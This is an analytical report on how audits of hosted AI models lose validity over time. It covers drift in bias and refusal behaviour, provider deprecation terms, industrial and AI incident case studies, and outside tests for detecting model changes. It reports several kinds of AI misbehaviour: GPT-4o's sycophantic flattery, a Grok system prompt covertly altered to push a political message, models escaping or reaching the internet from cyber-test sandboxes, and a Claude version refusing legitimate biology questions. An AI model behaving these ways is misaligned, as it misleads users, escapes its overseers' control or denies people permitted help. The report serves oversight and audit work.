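Facchini tested whether an audit result still describes the model a customer gets by calling the same model name a year later. The audit ran on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026, and involved 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

In the test, the model plays a venture capitalist. It reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool, with the founder's name and university, and decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder varies. There are 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins. Each name is paired with an elite and a less prestigious university in the United States (Harvard and Utah), Britain (Oxford and Sussex) and China (Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology). That gives 216 founder profiles, and each model judges every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls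 per run. In this *factorial design*, every characteristic appears equally often with every other, so a difference between founders from elite and less prestigious universities cannot come from their names.

Facchini focused on the extra money that models gave to founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair. It was a good test case because it was large and appeared in every model, which makes a real change easier to tell from noise. Facchini measured the premium with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

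Three of the four models audited in 2025 could not be audited again in the same way. On 14 May 2026, the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. A one-year certificate, which New York City accepts for hiring tools, would have remained valid for more than three months after each withdrawal.

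Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same pinned, dated identifier. Facchini sent it byte-for-byte identical prompts.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 offered (Cohen's d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
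| Han Chinese name rather than white American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name rather than white American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name rather than white American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name rather than white American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university rather than American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

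The elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, on an average investment of roughly €120,000, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so changes at least this large would appear about once in 200 times if the model's pattern had stayed the same.

It is much less certain which effects changed. If every answer counts as a separate observation, the falls in the elite premium and the French advantage are both statistically significant. But the 5,400 answers share only 36 names, and a model may treat one French name differently from another. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test, which treated the names as the observations and corrected for testing nine effects at once, and found no statistically significant change in any single effect.

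That does not show that the elite premium stayed the same. Even before the correction, the stricter test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more, and the observed fall was 0.10. A separate test ruled out a change as large as 0.20. The premium therefore probably shrank somewhat. An auditor who relied on the 2025 report would still have been right about the broad claim that GPT-4.1 favours elite graduates, but probably wrong about its treatment of French names.

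The change was also uneven across university pairs, which the average doesn't show. The premium for Harvard over Utah fell from about €29,000 to €18,000, while those for Oxford over Sussex and Tsinghua over Harbin hardly changed. Facchini examined this difference only after seeing the data, so it needs another test, but it suggests that a single summary figure can miss most of a change.

The GPT-4.1 result calls for caution because the paper is a preprint and Facchini formed the hypotheses about change only after collecting the first two rounds of data. In 2025 the program did not store which model had answered, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested it. The answers also can't be used to tell whether OpenAI changed how it served the model (version drift) or put another model behind the name (product drift),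 though either would equally mislead a customer who relied on the 2025 result.

### What successor models kept

When a provider retires a model, a customer usually moves to its successor and may hope that the old audit still applies. Facchini found that the direction of the bias carried over. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the basic test, across every provider and date, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In October 2026, six models also judged five other kinds of start-up, from logistics software to a marketplace for children's clothes. Including the original pitch, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini attributes the shared bias to the models having learned from similar records of investors who rewarded elite degrees.

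The size and form of the bias were less stable. In 2025 DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement, although the overall gap had more than doubled.

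The choice of measure can also mislead. Mistral's gap in euros fell slightly, but its d rose from 0.23 to 0.51, which makes the bias look twice as large. The d rose because the new model's amounts varied much less, so a similar gap was larger relative to their spread.

The full pattern of nine effects differed between old and new models at all four providers. For three providers, Facchini tested the old model a year before its successor, so the passage of time could account for part of the difference. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day. The newer one had nearly twice the elite gap, about €25,000 against €13,000, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction.

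Facchini suggests that regulators could audit a whole class of models, since a property that every model shares will outlast any one of them. This would work for a warning such as "these models favour elite graduates", but not for a rule with a numerical limit, because the value compared with the limit has to be measured on the model in use.

### The same models five weeks later

The October 2026 audit included a repeat of the September test, and the results show how much can change in five weeks.

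| Model in September 2026 | Elite premium in September | Elite premium in October | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | No detectable change |
| Mistral Large (December 2025 version) | 0.51 | 0.57 | No change that survived correction |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 | No detectable change |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | Halved, but did not pass the stricter test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | Changed, and passed the stricter test |
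| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | Google had replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Among the models whose names had not changed, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a robust change in its elite premium. Its answers also clustered more at a single figure, with exactly €420,000 offered in about 5 per cent of cases in September and 28 per cent in October. Facchini had changed neither the code nor the settings, and the model name returned with each answer was the same. But Facchini repeated the audit only once for each model, and so cannot say whether the model's behaviour really changed or the variation between runs was unusually large.

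GPT-5.6 Sol's premium moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini interprets its October result as instability rather than drift. An auditor who tested such a model on a single afternoon might record a figure that was unreliable by that evening.

These results allow a very rough estimate of the rate used in the unavailability formula. Six models over 34 days come to about 200 days of service, with two fairly clear changes (Claude and Gemini), or about one change per 100 days. With only two events, the true average time between changes could be anything from about a month to more than two years. Both changes were in how a model divides up money, and these may be more or less frequent than failures of a safety filter.

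### Refusals and other safety behaviour

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records how often they refuse. The system detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more pages related to Israel, and in early September, GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion.

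From 15 August, when a model said that a page was too long, the researchers' system shortened the text and tried again. This could have distorted the August comparison, but it should have reduced refusals, so it is unlikely to explain a rise. The system also recognises refusals by phrases collected in the first round, so it will count too few if a model starts to refuse in different words. The results cover only refusals to repeat harmless text, and do not show whether the models became more willing to help with something dangerous.

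*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger change in simulated conversations with vulnerable users. An AI model played a person drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories over 20 turns of conversation. A grader counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In August 2025, the GPT-5 chat model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, the model offered under the same name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor.

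The comparison uses only 14 conversations for each date, and the August results came from an earlier project. But GPT-4o went through the same two sets of tests and behaved about the same both times, so a difference in procedure probably does not explain the reversal. The name gpt-5-chat-latest is an *alias*, a general name that a provider can point at newer versions, so customers who use it should expect changes. Here the change was for the better, and by the second date the poor August result applied to a model that customers no longer received.

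A repeated audit also has to use the same route to the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on its website and in none through the API. An auditor who used the website one year and the API the next would wrongly report a collapse in safety. In the same study, GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 of 20 times in one API test and 3 of 20 in a later one. This drop is weak evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 45 per cent of the time.

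Reports of repeated tests should therefore state the smallest change the test could have detected. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), none of the earlier studies it reviews states this, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues. Facchini's paper, which came out a month later, states the smallest change its test could have detected.

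*RefusalBench* (2026) compared refusals by three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were indistinguishable, but version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had answered and answered none that version 4.6 had refused. Those 23 prompts were legitimate research questions, and the extra refusals did not make the model better at catching harmful prompts. By contrast, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than older ones. On the biology prompts, an audit of version 4.5 would have described version 4.6 well but not version 4.7, and a customer could not have known this without a new test.

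AI models tend to resemble their predecessors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour was more stable within a family of models than between families. Meta's Llama models, for example, remained cautious over several generations. This fits Facchini's finding that the direction of a bias persists.

### What providers promise about changes

Facchini also read the public documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI on 29 October 2026, and classified 43 passages. The companies' stated minimum notice for withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

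| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the model retired in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn from the service used; notice not recorded |
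| Google | None | 3½ months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare stated and actual notice periods in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often providers break such promises. Even a full six months' notice would not cover a yearly audit interval.

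The promises also have little legal force. No contract that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day promise, for example, appears in its documentation, which it can edit, and not in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

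Four of the six companies offer pinned identifiers, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind one will stay fixed. Even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

Anthropic used the exclusion on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A customer who had pinned the model and audited its refusals in May would have had the same model in July, but the audit would not have covered the new filter, which may be the most important part for a safety audit.

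Model replacements have published dates. Google's list of changes, for example, records that it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026. But providers often don't publish a date when they change how they serve the same model, so the documents cannot show whether such a change caused the changes in GPT-4.1 or Claude Fable 5.1.

Only one person classified the passages, so it is unknown how far a second reader would have agreed. Facchini discloses using Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study, to help retrieve and classify the documents and to draft much of the paper. Facchini checked each classification against its source and published the list, and most of the claims are simple enough for a reader to verify.

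Because contracts allow these changes and competition encourages them, Facchini argues that anyone who claims an old audit result is still valid should have to prove it. This reverses the NRC's presumption of operability and is a better fit for a hospital whose provider controls the model. The hospital could prove that the result still holds by repeating part of the original audit.

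## Accidents and AI incidents in which the real state differed from the believed one

Repeated audits can show that a system changed, but they seldom show how. Accident investigators can often find out how, because they can interview staff, read logs and recover data from wreckage. In seven well-documented cases, three from older industries and four from AI companies, people relied on a system state that had changed or had never existed.

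### Safety equipment left disabled after a test

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began to shut down. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the plant had emergency pumps to replace the lost supply. These started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from the President's Commission that investigated the accident, nobody noticed for eight minutes.

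Staff had closed the valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps, and the operators believed they were open again. The President's Commission could not establish why they were closed on the 28th. The simplest explanation is that nobody reopened them after the test, in which case the reactor ran for about two days without a working emergency water supply. But somebody may have closed them by mistake later, from a control point elsewhere in the plant, or the operators may have closed them in the first confused minutes of the accident.

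Lights on the control panel showed whether the valves were open, but a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Nobody systematically checked the valves at shift changes. The nuclear presumption of operability depends on staff noticing contrary information between tests. Here the panel probably showed that information for two days, among dozens of other warnings that staff had learned to ignore.

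The Commission concluded that the eight-minute loss of emergency water caused by the closed valves distracted the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. A relief valve that stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, draining cooling water, did far more harm. A panel light had gone out, so the operators thought the relief valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. A hospital dashboard that displays "filter on" could be misleading in the same way if it shows only the setting and nobody tests whether the filter blocks anything.

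At the Buncefield oil depot in southern England, equipment could pass a test and be left disabled afterwards. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol. According to *Buncefield*, the report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in Britain, the tank had a gauge for staff to monitor the level and an independent high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. According to BTW Media's timeline, the gauge display stopped rising at 3.05 a.m., petrol began escaping through the roof vents at about 5.37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6.01.

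Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever. They then had to refit a padlock so that the lever could not fall or stay in the wrong position (Elliott, 2016, *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*). According to Human Factors 101, a website on human error in industry, the supplier never told the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator how important the padlock was. A technician who didn't know what it was for could therefore move the lever, see the switch respond correctly, and leave the switch unable to detect a full tank. The technician would then sign an accurate test record for a switch that no longer worked.

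It is uncertain how long the switch on Tank 912 had been out of action. If its last test disabled it, the fault lasted from that test until the explosion. The site had let tanks operate for months without working high-level switches, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

Plenty of information at Buncefield contradicted the believed state. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August 2005, and staff had given up logging its faults. The company had fitted a new type of high-level switch without assessing the change, and operating staff said the switch did not work, although maintenance tests indicated that it did. The maintenance contractor's workers had also scored well in a recent evaluation, but IChemE notes that the evaluation focused on whether they wore the right protective equipment. A manager could have taken the good score as reassurance about the tanks.

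The third fault arose from a test of an aircraft cabin the night before Helios Airways flight 522 left Cyprus on 14 August 2005. To check the Boeing 737 for air leaks, an engineer had to set the pressurisation selector to manual, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, and it stayed there. In manual mode the aircraft does not control cabin pressure automatically, so the crew must set a valve by hand. The cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed, and the pilots misread the warnings and lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens at 12.03, almost three hours after take-off. All 121 people on board died.

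The engineer checked the cabin but not the selector. His log entry recorded only the pressure test, according to Situation Room, a summary of the official findings. The pilots then had three chances to notice the selector's setting, in the preflight procedure and in the checklists before engine start and after take-off. A green light on the panel also indicates manual mode. The investigators listed the pilots' failure to recognise the setting first among the direct causes, according to the Cyprus Mail's *SUMMARY of the Greek Air Accident Investigating Committee report*. Pilots who have found a selector in automatic on hundreds of flights may well stop looking at it properly.

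The wreckage was misleading because the impact had knocked the selector into another position. Code7700, a website for pilots, reports that a memory chip had recorded the selector in manual from before the flight until the crash. The airline disputed this, saying its tests showed it was "next to impossible" for such a jet to take off in manual. *Cypriot airliner crash*, a press report copied to an aviation forum, says a Boeing pilot disagreed with the airline because the valve might have been partly open. The chip's record is much better evidence than the airline's argument about what pilots could have done.

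In all three cases the check itself is the likely source of the fault. The evidence is strongest for Helios and weakest for Three Mile Island, where the Commission left other explanations open. In the unavailability formula, mistakes of this kind add about the same amount to unavailability however often staff test, so more frequent tests would not have helped. The plants and the airline needed somebody to confirm, after the test, that the equipment was back in its working position. Even that confirmation can fail if the person doing it expects to find everything normal, as happened in the three missed checks on flight 522. It would be safer to design the equipment so that it returns to its working position by itself, or so that nobody can finish the test until it has.

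### An unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people who tag it on the social network X. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without permission. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. That day Grok replied to dozens of posts with information about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*).

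The verified state was the Grok system prompt that had passed xAI's code review. Someone bypassed that review to change the prompt, and xAI did not disclose who, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and bizarrely off topic. xAI published its explanation the next day.

The same thing had happened three months earlier, in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that described Musk and President Trump as spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). An employee could still change the live prompt without review in May, despite any fixes xAI had made since February.

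Cheddar reported that after the second incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for incidents around the clock. The restriction on employees matters most because it addresses the cause. The monitoring team would shorten an incident like this one, but it can respond only to visible effects.

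Publishing the prompts on GitHub gives the public a baseline, but readers can't tell whether the servers are using the published text. If an employee edited the live prompt directly, the public file would not change. xAI could catch such an edit within minutes by having a program compare the two, but outsiders would need cryptographic proof of which prompt is running (attestation).

All of this comes from xAI's statements and press reports of them. No outside investigator has published an account of how the employee bypassed the review, so it is hard to judge whether the new measures prevent someone from bypassing it the same way.

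### Approved changes with effects that nobody had tested for

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to make its personality more helpful. The update went through the company's normal release process but made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise safety concerns for people with mental health problems.

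Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests and tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The testers had only an impression to set against good results, and OpenAI went ahead. A similar impression would probably not have been enough to challenge a nuclear operator's decision either. The NRC's rule works better for a pump, whose flow anyone can measure, than for a chatbot's manner. OpenAI has since said that it will let qualitative concerns block a release even when the figures look good.

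OpenAI released the GPT-4o update on 25 April and began to withdraw the faulty version about three days later, on 28 April. By 29 April the old version was back for all free users, with paying users to follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The company had been watching early usage, but widespread reports from users made the problem obvious (VentureBeat, 2025).

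The fault probably arose in training. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" that users can click immediately after an answer, and people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI also suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had caused the fault in combination. A provider could miss such a combined effect under the EU's rule on substantial modification if it assesses each update only in isolation.

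The 25 April update was the latest of several major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, all released under the same model name. If a hospital had tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT in early April, its result would have been for a different model than the one in ChatGPT between 25 April and the return of the old version. Comparing the configuration with OpenAI's approved baseline would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had approved the new version.

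The faults that Anthropic introduced in August 2025 lasted much longer. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three separate errors in the software and servers that ran its Claude models. The company had not meant to change the models' behaviour.

The earliest fault, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025).

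On 25 August Anthropic also deployed a wrong setting to one type of server. The setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or broke the syntax of code, and Anthropic withdrew it on 2 September. Around the same time, a code change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates the model's software into instructions for the chips. As a result, Claude Haiku 3.5 gave worse answers for almost two weeks. Engineers had removed an older workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding this bug.

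Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to any single cause. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished rolling it out on its own service on 16 September. It declared the incident resolved the next day on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

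Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake. Another possible reason is that misrouting a small share of requests barely changes the average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly, and that every misrouted answer is wrong. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the score falls only to about 79.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, the company would have to ask about 60,000 fresh questions before the change and another 60,000 after it. In the worst hour, fewer than 200 each time would be enough. Real misrouted answers were often only somewhat worse, so the number of questions needed would be higher in both cases.

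The harm was also uneven, which an average does not show. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests probably went there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, but on Google's cloud platform the fault affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests. An auditor testing the models on Google's platform would almost certainly have found nothing, while one whose session stuck to a wrong server might have concluded that the whole service had deteriorated.

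In response, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live service, according to Learn Anthropic, a copy of the company's material. The character test should catch a repeat of that fault, but it would not have caught the changes that made Claude Code worse seven months later, because the answers were still fluent and in the right alphabet.

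### Test environments that were never isolated

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can attack computer systems, because a model that is good at this could help criminals. The tests use practice networks with invented targets. Anthropic runs them without the filters used on its released models, so the practice network's isolation is a major protection for everyone outside it.

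Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of the test networks built by an outside firm, Irregular, had been connected to the internet. Anthropic had written in the instructions for each test that there was no internet access, and neither company knew otherwise. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, the open connection affected real organisations.

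Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its partner, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that some realistic tests need a controlled connection, which may help explain why the two companies assumed different things. Neither company describes a date when the networks were properly sealed or a later change that opened them, so the setting was probably wrong from the start.

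Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real organisation, but for one name they missed a little-known website that already used it. Even a correct check can become outdated, because somebody can register a new website at any time. Irregular now plans to check the names again before each run.

Irregular and Anthropic give different accounts of the extent of the problem. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each incident it disclosed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that tests for OpenAI and Meta had the same misconfiguration. The three competitors had relied on the same supplier's networks, so one error made them all wrong about those networks at the same time.

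Anthropic found the problem only because of an unrelated failure at another company. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and identified its three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

The earliest incident known at first dated from April, so the open connection seemed to have gone unnoticed for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which doubled that period. Its July search had missed the set of records containing this incident. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The company then scanned about 481 million records, going far beyond the original tests, and found no other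 case as serious. METR has agreed to conduct its own investigation.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first disclosure, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling can easily miss something so rare. A reviewer who read one record in ten would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six runs, and would still have needed to recognise it. Irregular points out that this is difficult because the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious-looking activity that is supposed to be there.

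It would have been far easier to test the connection directly by trying to open an ordinary website from inside each practice network before the first run. This test takes seconds and does not depend on what happens later. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run continuously.

### Which check would have caught each fault

The seven cases fall into four kinds, though some belong to more than one. The Buncefield accident came after a test, but nobody who used the switch understood the padlock, so the arrangement had arguably never been right. Anthropic's serving faults came from intended software changes that had accidental effects.

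| Case | Kind of fault | Time unseen | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Accidental, probably left by a test | About two days | A second person confirms the valve positions after the test and at each change of shift |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Accidental, left by a test; perhaps never correct | Uncertain | Someone who knows the padlock's purpose inspects it after the test |
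| Helios 522, 2005 | Accidental, left by a test | From the night before the flight until after the crash | The engineer confirms that the selector is back in automatic, and the crew checks it again |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised | Hours | A program compares the live prompt with the approved one |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Approved | Up to three days | A test for sycophancy before release |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | Approved changes with accidental effects | About a month for the longest | Frequent tests of the live service on every type of server |
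| Isolation of cyber tests, 2026 | Never correct | About six months | An attempt to reach the internet from inside before each run |

Comparing settings with a baseline would have worked well for the closed valves, the pressurisation selector and Grok's prompt, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o. It might have done harm in the cyber tests, because the two companies had different ideas of what the setting should be. If Irregular had recorded an open connection as the approved state, every later comparison would have passed. Only a test of the network itself would have shown whether it was sealed.

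A yearly audit would probably have missed most of the AI faults. Suppose an auditor visits on one random day in the year and always recognises a fault that is present. The chance that the visit falls in the three days before OpenAI began withdrawing its update is less than 1 per cent. The chance is about 12 per cent for the 42 days of Anthropic's routing fault, and it reaches about half only for the unsealed test networks. These figures are optimistic, since Anthropic's own engineers had trouble recognising the routing fault while it was happening.

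How quickly people discovered each fault depended mostly on whether it bothered anyone. Grok's strange replies appeared in public and lasted hours, and millions of ChatGPT users could notice the flattery. Slightly worse answers from Claude took weeks to notice. The open network connection inconvenienced nobody who could report it, and it lasted the longest of the four. A hospital should therefore schedule tests for the parts where faults are least likely to draw complaints, such as the dose filter and the assistant's permissions, and can rely more on doctors to report slow or badly written answers.

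### Why the cases cannot supply a failure rate

These cases show how a verified state can be lost, but not how often. They are known because they ended in disaster, embarrassed a company in public or led it to publish an account. No well-known report describes the earlier tests at Three Mile Island after which staff reopened the valves. No scheduled audit found any of the seven faults, but faults that auditors catch early seldom become incidents, so the cases are weak evidence of how many faults audits catch.

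The choice of companies is also uneven. Anthropic accounts for two of the four AI cases and for the Claude Code episodes of 2026, possibly only because it publishes more about its failures than others do. The Greek, American and British investigators were independent of the organisations that had failed, but nearly all the evidence on the AI cases so far comes from the companies themselves. The fourth incident shows that a company's first account can understate how long a fault lasted even when the company doesn't intend to mislead.

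Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is the share of runs in which the open connection led to serious consequences. An auditor would want to know what share of the test networks had the wrong setting, which this figure does not show.

In a separate exercise in April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its model training environments for about a month so that staff could test them and rebuild the review process. Anthropic says it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from wrong settings to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. This figure is a better guide to how often faults occur than any of the seven cases, because the company checked the environments in use without waiting for one to cause harm. However, it combines several kinds of fault, some of them probably present from the beginning, and Anthropic admits that its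 reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

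## Detecting changes in an AI service from outside

A hospital that relies on a hosted model can only send requests and see the answers, because it can't read the provider's logs or inspect its servers. Researchers have developed several tests that use this access to check whether a served model is still the one an auditor examined.

The hospital could instead rely on the provider's own labels. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to some answers to identify the setup that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, not even the pinned, dated ones, referred to a stable enough setup. The code is weak evidence about behaviour, because it may change when the provider has only moved the model to other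 machines.

### Changed or unchanged

Because an unchanged model's answers also vary, the tester needs a statistical test. Let P be the distribution of answers to some chosen prompts on the day of the audit, and Q the distribution today. The test decides between two hypotheses:

H₀: P = Q (unchanged)  H₁: P ≠ Q (changed)

A *false alarm* is a report of a change that did not happen, and a *missed change* is a real change that the test fails to report. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real change. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes, and the only way to reduce both with the same test is to collect more answers, which costs money. Frequent checks need a strict threshold because, at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that scientists often accept, an hourly check would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

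A tester can compare a service with its past behavior or with a trusted copy of the model. *KBF* (2026) presents a test that uses a trusted copy. It describes comparisons with past behavior as poorly suited to testing resellers, who often change their suppliers and settings. For a hospital with an audit from January, the service's behavior at that time is the right comparison, provided that somebody recorded the model's answers then.

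### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. These log probabilities contain far more information than the answer alone. If a model's probability of starting with "The" falls from 62 to 58 per cent, the answers will look much the same, but the difference will be immediately visible in the log probability.

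Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this information:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this, for example ten times, to form the "before" sample, and later collect an "after" sample of the same size.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample, because the values fluctuate with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling.
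4. Calculate S, the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. For n tokens with averages aᵢ before and bᵢ after, S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
5. Shuffle all 20 answers into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups hardly ever differ by as much as S, the model has probably changed.

The test works even though the letter "x" has nothing to do with medicine or safety, because most changes to a model alter nearly all of its weights and so slightly shift its response to every input.

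Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure sensitivity. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by training it further on new examples (*fine-tuning*), adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. The alterations range from large to tiny, and the smallest fine-tuning change is one training step on one conversation. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models and compared their method with two others. One compares scores on 100 algebra questions, and the other compares the wording of longer answers.

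Each method's score is its *AUC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen changed model as more different than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

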